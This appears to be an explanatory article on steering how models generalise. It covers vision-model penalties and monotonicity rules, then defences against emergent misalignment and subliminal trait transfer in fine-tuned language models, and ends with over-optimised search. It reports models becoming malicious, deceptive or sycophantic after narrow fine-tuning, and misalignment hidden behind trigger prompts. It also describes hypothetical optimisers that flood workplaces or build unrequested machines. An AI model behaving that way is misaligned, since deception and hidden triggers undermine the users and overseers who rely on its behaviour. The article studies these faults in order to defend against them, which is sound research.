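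Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured performance out of distribution. They used four BREEDS tests, which train a classifier on some members of a category and test it on others. For example, a classifier trained on Dalmatians might have to recognise a poodle as a dog. Fine-tuning improved every model on all four tests. It also raised every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the models learned categories from a single example of each, fine-tuning improved performance in 32 of 40 comparisons.

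*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives more detailed results. Over six variations on a standard image test, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average. On corrupted photographs and on drawings or sculptures, the average gain was under 2 points and the SigLIP models got slightly worse. On these variations, a newer model, SigLIP2, gained almost nothing from fine-tuning and sometimes lost accuracy. Some of the improved scores were still low. For example, an ordinary classifier got only 15.2 per cent of ImageNet-A right after fine-tuning.

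The human judgements were responsible for only part of this. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that was not trained on them, its students made most of the same gains in learning from single examples. Using the human judgements added a small but consistent improvement there, and a larger one in agreement with people. On triplets from different categories, the ordinary classifier's agreement rose from 36 per cent to 56 per cent with the teacher trained without human judgements, and to 68 per cent with the human-aligned one. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the human data also mattered more on BREEDS, because some students outperformed their teacher on one of its tests, but this evidence is indirect.

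Most of the training signal was therefore the teacher's own extrapolation from 1,854 objects to over a million photographs. The researchers checked this extrapolation by asking people about cases where models trained with and without the human data disagreed. Every participant agreed more often with the model trained on human data. This check wouldn't work for objects that people don't understand. People also can't see the difference between a poisoned burrito and a safe one, so a model that matched their judgements perfectly would represent the two as similar.

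### Penalising a model for the wrong reasons

A person who sees a classifier call a husky a wolf because of the snow can say what went wrong: the background shouldn't count. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put that kind of remark into the loss:

−Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here p(n,k) is the probability the model gives to class k for example n, and y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The last sum is the usual penalty on large weights θ. In the middle sum, x(n,d) is feature d of example n, such as the brightness of one pixel, and the derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that feature changes slightly. A(n,d) is 1 if a person marked the feature as irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. The middle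 sum therefore grows when the model's predictions are sensitive to features that people marked as irrelevant.

The classifier trained on wolves in snow shows the effect. It scored a photograph by w₁a + w₂b, with a for the white background and b for the wolf-like shape. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fitted its training data, and gradient descent settled on 0.8 and 0.4. If someone marks the background as irrelevant, and we apply the penalty to the score itself for simplicity, the loss becomes

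(2w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ₁w₁²

because the derivative of the score with respect to a is w₁. For any positive λ₁ the minimum is at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which is the intended rule. A general preference for small weights had chosen the wrong rule, and one piece of knowledge about what the features mean is enough to correct it.

Ross and colleagues tested the full loss on handwritten digits. In a corner of each image they put a small grey square, whose shade revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network classified 99.6 per cent of the training images correctly but only 55 per cent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as the network achieved on digits without squares.

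People can mark just some of the examples. When two rules fitted a set of simple coloured images equally well, marking about 5 per cent of the images moved the network from one rule to the other. Marking 50 images, or 0.2 per cent, was enough when every training batch included some marked ones.

Choosing λ₁ is harder. Developers usually set such numbers by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same grey squares, this check will favour a network that uses the squares. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the loss for wrong answers. Raising it much further stops the network from learning from the labels, so its answers are no better than guesses.

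They also had a version for cases in which nobody knows which features to mark. It trains a network, marks the features that most affected the network's answers, trains another network to avoid them, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the networks. The second network ignored the grey squares, though later ones sometimes used them again. Lee and colleagues' later method of training several heads to differ has a similar purpose.

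The derivative measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss a model's dependence on the background. For example, the rule "wolf if whiteness is above 1" uses only the background. But at a = 2, making the background slightly whiter or darker doesn't change the rule's output, so the penalty is zero.

### When the explanation improves and the answers don't

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Doctors and engineers have used such maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of a scan. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) report evidence against their initial assumption that a network with a better map will also perform better on scans from new hospitals.

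In their first experiment, a network had to tell artificial images with one cross from those with two. The training images also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. In the test images, these positions were reversed. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and systematically misclassified the test images. The penalty from Ross and colleagues stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy.

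Viviano and colleagues proposed a different penalty. It compares the network's internal representation of an image with its representation of the same image after shuffling the pixels outside the region an expert has marked:

classification loss + λ‖o(x) − o(x shuffled)‖

where o is the output of a chosen layer. If the network pays attention to the box, shuffling changes o and the penalty rises. This worked on the crosses. So did training only on shuffled images, although the saliency maps of the resulting network still highlighted the box. In that case a network with a bad map gave good answers.

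They then used real X-rays in which the link between a disease and the hospital, or between a disease and the angle of the picture, differed between training and testing. To score a map, they selected as many of its strongest pixels as the expert's region contained, then divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. If each set has 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or one third. Methods that used the experts' regions improved accuracy on the shifted data, but how well a network's map matched the experts' regions was not strongly related to how well the network generalised.

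One explanation from Viviano and colleagues is that the cause of poor generalisation may have no particular location in the image. For example, if one hospital's machine makes every picture slightly brighter, a network can identify the hospital from the brightness of the lungs. Its map can then highlight exactly the area a doctor would examine, even though the network is using the wrong clue. The penalty can therefore be useful even if the map is not a reliable sign that it has worked. Someone who relies on the map because they can't test the system on new cases may be reassured for no good reason.

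Recent work has made the marks more detailed and automated the marking. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use a language model to list features of each category, such as "long beak", and a second model to find them in the photographs. They then fine-tune a vision model so that its relevance map, similar to a saliency map, gives more weight to those features than to the background. A model that had misclassified a newt as a scorpion because of the textured ground behind it classified it correctly after this training. The method used only 1,500 photographs, three for each of 500 categories, and improved several models' performance on ImageNet-A and on a test with objects seen from unusual angles.

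The maps also improved, but given Viviano's results, we can't conclude that this caused the better accuracy. A language model's list of features also doesn't establish what matters to people. Such a list works for newts because people have written a lot about them. Developers have also tried removing a concept from a language model during fine-tuning, which raises related problems.

### Rules about direction

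Marking a feature as irrelevant is sometimes the wrong correction. Ross and colleagues cite a model, described by Caruana and others in 2015, that was meant to identify high-risk pneumonia patients. It learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, because they had received better care and so had done better. Marking asthma as irrelevant would stop the model from using a real risk factor. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, and Ross and colleagues suggested a future extension that would let people specify the direction of a feature's effect.

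A monotonicity constraint does this. It requires that the output never falls when a chosen input rises and all the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a lender has given credit scores of 2, 3 and 3 to people with incomes of 1, 2 and 3 (in tens of thousands, say). The curve

−0.5x² + 2.5x

fits all three exactly. At an income of 6 it gives −3, which nearly everyone would call absurd. A monotone rule that fits the same scores has to give at least 3.

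It can give any amount more. For every m that isn't negative, the rule

1 + min(x, 2) + m × max(0, x − 3)

fits the three scores and never falls. At an income of 6 it gives 3 + 3m, which is 3 if m = 0 and 303 if m = 100. Between incomes of 2 and 3, in contrast, every monotone rule that fits must give exactly 3, because it can't rise above 3 and come back down. The constraint is tightest between the examples, where there was least to worry about, and beyond them it sets a limit on one side only. A limit on the other side needs another piece of knowledge. If the score can rise by at most 1 for each unit of income, the answer at 6 is between 3 and 6.

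The same thing happens with the curves x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). A rule that the curve must never fall excludes every negative k, including the one that gives −494 at x = 10. It also excludes every k above 1, because those curves dip near x = 2. But it allows every k from 0 to 1, and so every value from 10 to 514 at x = 10.

A designer can enforce the rule by penalising downward slopes or by building it into the model. The slope of the lender's first curve is 2.5 − x, which is −0.5 at an income of 3, so a squared penalty there is 0.25λ. A penalty that checks the slope only at the three training incomes would not penalise a curve that is flat at 3 and falls steeply afterwards. The rule with m can't fall at any income, because it is a sum of parts that never fall. Some common decision-tree software, such as XGBoost, also has an option to build in such constraints.

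How much accuracy a monotonicity constraint loses depends on what other functions the model can represent. The rule with m is monotonic and fits the lender's scores perfectly, so the constraint doesn't reduce its accuracy. If the lender insists on a quadratic curve that doesn't fall before an income of 6, the best one misses the three scores by about 0.13, 0.29 and 0.16, and gives 3.75 at 6.

The constraint worsens the fit more when the data contradict it. Suppose that 15 per cent of 900 pneumonia patients without asthma return to hospital, but only 10 per cent of 100 patients with asthma do. A model that must not predict a lower risk for patients with asthma fits best by predicting 14.5 per cent for both groups. This removes the absurd conclusion that asthma is protective, but the model still treats asthma as harmless, because neither the records nor the constraint shows how these patients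 would do with ordinary care.

The rule only covers cases where all the other inputs stay the same, which leaves another gap. If people with higher incomes tend to have more bank accounts, a model could raise the score slightly for income and lower it sharply for each account. The model would satisfy the rule but still give many richer applicants lower scores than poorer ones. Closing this gap requires finding the other inputs that stand in for income and adding a rule for each.

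### Features nobody has named

Of these constraints, only a shape rule built into the model holds for every possible input. But a rule about income, for example, applies to the recorded number, which may differ from what people mean by income. If some applicants began to receive most of their pay in a form that the lender's records don't count, the rule would still hold for the recorded number but would no longer protect them. Penalties based on similarity or explanations guarantee nothing even on familiar inputs, because they only lower an average over the training examples. A network can also satisfy them on those examples and behave differently elsewhere.

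These constraints can, however, improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, as they did in several of these experiments. Penalising the grey squares removed a clue that was almost perfect in training, but raised the network's test accuracy by about 40 points. This happens when people's knowledge about the features is correct and the training data are misleading. If people mark a useful feature as irrelevant, the same penalty removes it. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgements contain errors and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so they don't think perfect agreement with people is always desirable.

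All of these methods also fail to constrain the learner where people have supplied nothing. In the loss from Ross and colleagues, A is 0 for any feature that nobody has marked. A triplet can compare only things that someone has pictures of, and a shape rule needs a named input with a known direction. Sotala attributed the problem of edge cases to new dimensions of the world, and these methods can't cover a dimension that nobody has noticed. A designer can use another model to fill in the missing judgements, as with the similarity teacher and the language model that listed beaks, but the constraint on the unfamiliar case then depends on how that model extrapolates.

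## Constraining how fine-tuned language models generalise

A person can mark the snow in a photograph as irrelevant to whether the animal is a wolf. Marking training data this way doesn't work when a language model learns to write insecure code and also begins to praise the Nazis, because no part of a code example is about Nazis. Developers can instead limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, or find the unwanted tendency inside the model and stop training from strengthening it. They can limit overall change without knowing what will go wrong, but this may also stop the model from learning what they want to teach it.

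### Ordinary regularisers and the choice of layers

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a bad habit spreads under ordinary regularisers. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers about a single field, such as medicine, that either gave unsafe advice or flattered the user (sycophancy). They used another language model to measure how often the same bad habit appeared in answers about the training field and about other fields, such as cooking or home repairs. The bad habit stands in for whatever a developer wants to teach, so the ideal result would be a high rate in the training field and a low rate elsewhere.

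The two rates lay close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. The slope β measures how quickly the fault spreads as the model learns it. For each pair of fields, one line fitted all five models and a wide range of training settings. In each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison, the line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation.

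The lines were less reliable for models that were not used to fit them. When the researchers fitted a line to four models and used it to predict the fifth's results, it typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy but only 67 per cent in unsafe advice. For unsafe advice spreading from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

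Neither weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, nor restricting fine-tuning to LoRA adapters changed the lines much. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope for unsafe advice varied by at most 0.13 across the weight-decay settings, and the slopes with LoRA stayed within 0.13 of those from training all the weights. A stronger setting reduced unsafe advice about cooking mainly because the model also learned less of the unsafe medical advice.

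The choice of layers made more difference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and fine-tuning normally adjusts all of them. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers, unsafe advice spread less if those layers came late in the stack. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If both lines had α = −0.5, an invented value, training the late layers would reduce unsafe home-repair advice only when more than half the medical answers were unsafe. With 98 per cent of medical answers unsafe, 78 per cent of home-repair answers would be unsafe after training the early layers and 59 per cent after training the late ones. With half the medical answers unsafe, both would give 31 per cent. With 16 per cent unsafe, the early layers would give 13 per cent and the late layers 19 per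 cent.

Training only the late layers gave a lower slope than training only the early layers in 48 of 50 within-model comparisons. In Qwen2.5-14B, it also gave a lower slope than training every layer, by a median of 0.28. Training only the early layers could be worse than training every layer. In one case with OLMo-3-7B, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three.

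None of this worked for sycophancy. Whichever layers the researchers trained, models flattered users about as often in other fields as in the training field. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice. When they altered the model's internal activity directly instead of its weights, changes to the middle layers had the greatest effect, and the slope didn't steadily rise or fall with depth. All their test questions asked for advice, so the study doesn't show whether training late layers would stop a model from saying it wants to enslave humans.

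### Staying close to the original model

A KL penalty limits changes in a model's output probabilities, whatever happens to its weights. Soligo's group kept bad medical advice narrow by applying one to answers in other fields, which required examples from the fields where trouble might appear. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied it to the training examples themselves. This would suit a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and can't foresee what they will teach them. The total loss is

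loss on the training answers + λ × D_KL(new model, original model)

where D_KL compares the probabilities that the two models give to each successive piece of text. Because the penalty covers the same examples as the lesson, it opposes the lesson too.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and every training example gives the second. Let p be the new model's probability for that answer and p₀ the original model's. The total loss is

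−log p + λ[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

With λ = 0.1, the value Kaczér and colleagues chose, the total is smallest at p = 0.996 if the original model assigned the answer a probability of 1 in 100, and at p = 0.69 if it assigned 1 in a million. The penalty therefore most affects answers to which the original model assigned almost zero probability. These include malicious replies to innocent questions, but also correct replies in a task with unfamiliar rules.

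Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code and on bad advice about law, medicine and security. Averaged over the four datasets, the KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8 per cent to 1.6 per cent. It also reduced bad answers in the field each model was trained on, from 36 per cent to 19 per cent.

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on harmless tasks. In one, the arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these problems from about zero to between 30 and 38 per cent, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0 or 1 per cent. The penalty did not impair learning on another task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model answered none of these correctly before training, 42 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning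 and 45 per cent with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how much the penalty would impair learning on realistic tasks.

They also tried penalising changes in the model's internal activity instead of its output. At the penalty strength they chose, 18.8 per cent of answers were still misaligned.

The timing of a KL penalty also matters. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers or solve school maths problems. They then removed any example that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student could then become more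 likely to name that animal as its favourite.

They set λ to 1 for the first third of training and then reduced it steadily to zero. With the maths solutions, the average increase in the probability of naming the animal fell from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The student's accuracy on maths problems rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The penalty reduced the accuracy gain more for Llama-3-8B, from 34.8 points to 27.5. Penalties that applied mainly at the end of training did worse than a constant one.

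These averages cover all of training because the preference often rose and fell. A method that only delayed the preference would therefore also score well. But the penalty didn't require knowing which animal the teacher preferred, which is a major advantage when a trait leaves no visible sign in the data.

### Monitoring a single trait

If the developer knows which trait to look for, a penalty can target changes in that trait alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, built such a penalty and compared it with a constant KL penalty. They instructed one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, to be malicious and had it write number sequences for training another copy, the student. After ordinary fine-tuning on these sequences, about 30 per cent of the student's answers to open questions were misaligned.

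| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Change in accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 points |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 points |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 points |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 points |
| On one monitored direction | 6.5% | 0.0 points |

To find the direction, Liu and colleagues gave the original model a fixed set of questions with several possible answers. They recorded the probability of each answer under instructions that expressed the trait and under neutral ones. The difference gives a pattern of which answers become more likely, and by how much, when the model has the trait. During training, they checked every five steps how far the student had moved along this pattern. If δ is that movement and h is the amount they were willing to tolerate, the penalty is

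λ[max(0, δ − h)² + max(0, −h − δ)²]

The penalty is zero while δ stays between −h and h, so the student can learn anything that doesn't move it along the pattern. Without a penalty, δ ended at about 1.6 for malice. If h were 0.2, the penalty would be 1.96λ for that movement and zero for a movement of 0.1.

The advantage over the KL penalty is large, but less certain than it appears in the table. The 6.5 per cent has a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three training runs. When the researchers used the method against animal preferences in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy on the number task by about 4 points. They also compared it only with a constant KL penalty, whereas the fading penalty that Yanagisawa's group used reduced accuracy only slightly in most models.

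One control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for why the method works. In a student model that had inherited a preference for owls, the penalty reduced mentions of owls from 15.4 per cent to 2.0 per cent, while a penalty on a random direction reduced them only to 13.0 per cent. But a penalty built from the same questions with the animals' labels shuffled reduced them to 2.6 per cent, although the student still moved some way along the owl pattern. Keeping the student's answers about animals steady may be enough, even if the penalty doesn't identify the right animal.

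### Removing a concept during training

Liu and colleagues measured the trait through the student's answers. Helena Casademunt and colleagues took a concept out of the model's internal activity in a 2025 method called concept ablation fine-tuning. First, they look for directions in that activity, meaning particular combinations of its internal numbers, that might represent concepts. Next, a person or another language model examines text on which a direction is especially active and decides what it represents. If the concept is unwanted, the researchers project it out during fine-tuning. If x is the internal activity and v is a direction of length 1, they replace x with

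x − (v · x)v

which removes exactly the part of x that lies along v.

Projection can stop the wolf classifier, which scores a photograph by w₁a + w₂b, from learning to use the background. Its training photographs have a = 2 for the white background and b = 1 for the wolf-like shape, and the correct score is 2. If v is the background direction, (1, 0), projection turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). The error no longer depends on w₁, so gradient descent leaves w₁ at zero and raises w₂ to 2. After training, the developer can stop projecting and still have the intended rule. As with the penalty on features that people mark as irrelevant, the training photographs don't change.

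Casademunt's group reported that the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold in a test of emergent misalignment. They also tried it on tasks in which a misleading cue predicted the right answer throughout training, and it worked in some cases but not others.

Projecting out the wrong direction can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the developer projects out (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of background and shape. The training photographes become (0.24, −0.32), and gradient descent from zero ends at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −4. These weights still give the training photographs exactly 2 after the developer stops projecting, because 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2, so accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the mistake. But a wolf on grass, with a = 0 and b = 1, scores −4. It would have scored 0.4 without any intervention and 2 if the developer had projected out the right direction.

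A deep network may also have several ways to represent the same thing. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that affect misalignment, then used a penalty to keep them close to their values in the original model. This suppressed emergent misalignment while the model still learned the training task, and the same features worked for several training fields. However, misalignment could return with longer training, and the evidence suggested that earlier parts of the network had bypassed the blocked features.

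Misalignment can return under any constraint on a chosen set of features. If the broad solution fits the data better than the narrow one, as Soligo's group found for bad medical advice, training still favours any route to it that the constraint leaves open. Liu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that longer training might let a trait develop outside the direction they monitor.

### Supplying the unwanted trait

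Preventive steering does the opposite of ablation, adding the unwanted direction during training. Kaczér and colleagues tested a version that begins by recording the model's internal activity while it answers questions under an instruction to be evil, and again under an instruction to be helpful. The average difference is an "evil" vector, e. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it to the internal activity at one layer:

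x + αe

Suppose a single number measures the malice in the model's answers, and it is 0 for the original model and 5 in the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning would move the model from 0 to 5. If the developer uses preventive steering, adding a vector that raises the number by 5 during training, the model already matches the examples, so training doesn't make it more malicious. Once the developer stops adding the vector, the model returns to 0. If the vector adds 8 instead, the model has to learn −3 to match the examples, and afterwards it will be less malicious than it was originally. Ablation works differently, by removing the unwanted direction's effect during training so that learning it wouldn't help the model match the examples.

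Inoculation prompting works on the same principle, but changes the prompt rather than the loss or the model's internal activity. The developer tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant", then restores the normal prompt after training. If the prompt already explains the bad answers, the model can produce them without adopting malice as its usual behaviour. Betley's group had seen a similar effect when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

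Another way is to add examples that the malicious hypothesis fits badly. Kaczér and colleagues had several deliberately misaligned models and one aligned model assign probabilities to ordinary, helpful answers. They ranked each answer by

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores about 0.5, while an answer that both kinds of model predict equally well scores zero. They mixed the highest-scoring answers into the training data, after removing refusals. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset that the method was meant to protect against.

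Averaging their results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four datasets gives these rates:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training field |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% randomly chosen helpful answers | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected helpful answers | 1.0% | 36.3% |

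The selected answers came closest to teaching the narrow lesson without causing broad misalignment, but randomly chosen ones did nearly as well. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset, so the small differences may not be reliable. Inoculation prompting was more effective in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Preventive steering did not always reduce learning in the training field. The rate of bad answers stayed at 51 per cent on insecure code but fell from 23 to 4 per cent on legal advice.

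Preventive steering failed when a smaller Qwen model was trained to solve maths problems with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With the evil vector added at a low strength, accuracy didn't improve, and at the strength used in the table it fell to 38 per cent. A model that learns from its own attempts may need those attempts to be reasonably good, and the added vector could have made them worse. Inoculation prompting and adding helpful examples caused no loss of accuracy in the same test.

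The results for added examples seem to conflict with those from Soligo's group. In that group's experiments, five good answers from other fields for every bad medical one were not enough to prevent broad misalignment, whereas here a small share of helpful answers almost eliminated it. The two groups used different models and different kinds of helpful answer, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Something in the added examples other than their helpfulness could also be partly responsible.

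### What the scores measure

Differences in the length of training answers can make a model seem immune to misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After the first round of risky advice, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to match, they could misalign the model again.

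They saw similar results with medical advice but studied only one model, and they don't establish how length had this effect. Still, any method that mixes in new examples could benefit from such a difference in length, so a fair test should compare the method with adding answers of the same length and style that don't separate the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

The usual score can also fall because a model has become worse at answering. Most studies have a language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. If 20 out of 100 answers are misaligned and half of those become garbled, the misalignment rate drops to 10 per cent even though the model is no less malicious. Kaczér and colleagues therefore report incoherent answers too. Incoherent answers were rarer with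 preventive steering or the KL penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning, so garbling doesn't explain the low misalignment rates under those two methods. Adding random helpful answers increased incoherence on some datasets.

A single score also combines very different faults. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, created a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight of them separately: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, and it leaves out any item on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, since a fault there would not be emergent. For each fault, they compare the rate r′ after fine-tuning with the rate r before it:

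(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This score is the deterioration caused by fine-tuning, as a fraction of the most that was possible from the starting rate. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5, and a rise from 0 to 20 per cent scores 0.2.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, for 104 fine-tuned models in total. They compared their benchmark with the eight questions that Betley's group made popular. The misalignment rate on those questions predicted the average over the eight faults well, with a correlation of 0.84, but it predicted much less well which faults had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one fault. Most of the largest gaps were in deception.

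Some changes hardly appeared in the usual rate, which is measured on the eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate that rounded to zero but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on bad answers to maths problems also gave a rate of zero but raised deception by 0.31. The models were already deceptive in 46 to 70 per cent of relevant answers before fine-tuning, so increases in deception are smaller in percentage points than they look. With a starting rate of 60 per cent, a score of 0.31 means a rise to about 72 per cent.

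Kaczér and colleagues measured general misalignment with those same eight questions, each in three formats. The low rates they found are good evidence that the most blatant malice became rare, but much weaker evidence about whether deception or sycophancy also fell. This matters because an "evil" vector may not represent either of them.

Some models may also barely need these constraints. In the benchmark, the average increase over the eight faults was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recently released models in the test. However, Domingues and colleagues caution that their form of LoRA left part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture unchanged, so fine-tuning may have had less effect on it. They trained each combination only once and used language models as judges, although a person checked some of the judgements.

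### When nobody knows which concept to block

To monitor a direction against malice, Liu and colleagues had to know that the teacher was malicious. They could cover two traits at once, reducing misaligned answers from 43 per cent to zero and mentions of owls from 21 to 2 per cent in a student that would otherwise have inherited both. But a developer who receives a file of number sequences has no reason to suspect that training on it would make the student mention owls. Adding a penalty for every trait anyone can name would increasingly restrict how the student could change, until the penalties together had much the same drawback as a general KL penalty.

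Developers may need to know only the general type of problem to defend against malice, so they could prepare a defence before they see a customer's data. The features in *BLOCK-EM* worked for several training fields, and Kaczér and colleagues used one evil vector against all four of their datasets. They also used models misaligned by advice on law, medicine and security to choose the helpful answers that protected against insecure code. Nobody has shown that the same defence would prevent faults that have little to do with malice.

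A developer could also fine-tune the model once without any constraint, see what changed, and then train it again with a constraint against the unwanted changes. This would probably have worked for the insecure code, where the first run produced praise for the Nazis. But it works only if the tests reveal the change, and a developer who asked only the usual eight questions would have found nothing wrong with many of the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code. Testing for more traits brings false alarms. If a developer checks 1,000 traits and investigates every change so large that chance would produce it only 5 per cent of the time, about 50 traits will seem to have changed even if fine-tuning altered none.

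Interventions can also hide emergent misalignment without removing it. In experiments by Dubiński and others, cited by Domingues and colleagues, models trained with some interventions passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger. With inoculation prompting, the most obvious trigger to test is the instruction to be evil, but a model may also respond to other features the training prompts shared.

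General constraints do not require developers to name a concept, but each has a drawback. A strong KL penalty can stop the model from learning what the developer intended, and training only late layers did not reduce sycophancy. To choose a constraint's strength, developers also need some measure of the harm they want to avoid, because performance on the training task is usually best with no penalty.

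Examining directions inside the model could reveal a concept that nobody thought to test for, but someone still has to recognise what a direction means and decide whether it is unwanted. This is feasible for malice, which people have written about at length. If a model were classifying things that only a future technology makes possible, as orthonormal imagined in 2015, the relevant direction might not correspond to any concept that people have. They might label it "unusual materials", which could be accurate for every text they examined and still give them no reason to remove the direction.

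## When a system searches for the highest-scoring case

Constraints on training can reduce the number of unfamiliar cases that a learner gets wrong, but they rarely reduce it to zero. Suppose a constraint works very well, and the learned rule wrongly accepts only one candidate in 10,000. If customers supply the candidates, say by uploading photographs, the rule makes this mistake about once in 10,000 uses. The risk can be far higher if a system generates many candidates itself, scores them with the rule and acts on the one with the highest score. If every wrongly accepted candidate outscores every sound one, the search goes wrong whenever it comes across at least one of them. For n random candidates, the probability of this is

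1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which is about 1 per cent for 100 candidates, 63 per cent for 10,000 and 99.995 per cent for 100,000. Making the rule ten times as accurate cuts the 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, but a search ten times as long brings it back to 63.

These figures depend on the assumption about scores. If the wrongly accepted candidates had the same average score and spread as the sound ones, one of them would win only once in 10,000 searches, however long each search was. Real cases usually fall between these two assumptions. A rule can be wrong by overestimating a candidate's score, and overestimated candidates tend to rank at the top.

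### Edge instantiation

The article *Edge instantiation* describes this as a general pattern, in which the highest-scoring option tends to be a weird extreme that people wouldn't recognise as what they asked for. The molecular smiling faces are an example. A system that turns a fixed volume of matter M into faces of volume v gets M/v faces, so halving v doubles the score. Nobody specified a size, so maximising the number of faces makes them as small as possible. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes.

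This explains why orthonormal, commenting on Sotala's post in 2015, was more worried about an AI choosing the best available action than about it misclassifying familiar suffering. An ambiguous rule might do little harm if the system picked at random among the cases that satisfy it, since most of those cases could be ordinary.

Simple patches may not help. In another of the article's thought experiments, someone tells a system to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the score rises with the amount of water, the system floods the workplace. If the developers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. If they give every full cauldron the same score, the system can still raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building machines that keep refilling it. If they then tell it to accept any plan at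 least 99.9 per cent likely to work, flooding the workplace also meets that standard, and some part of the system may favour that plan for an unrelated reason, such as needing less disk space.

Having a person inspect the highest-scoring case doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers a search through all possible future worlds for one that meets a list of criteria. If some terrible worlds meet the criteria and look attractive to anyone who inspects them, an unrestricted search will eventually find one, even though nobody designed that world to deceive.

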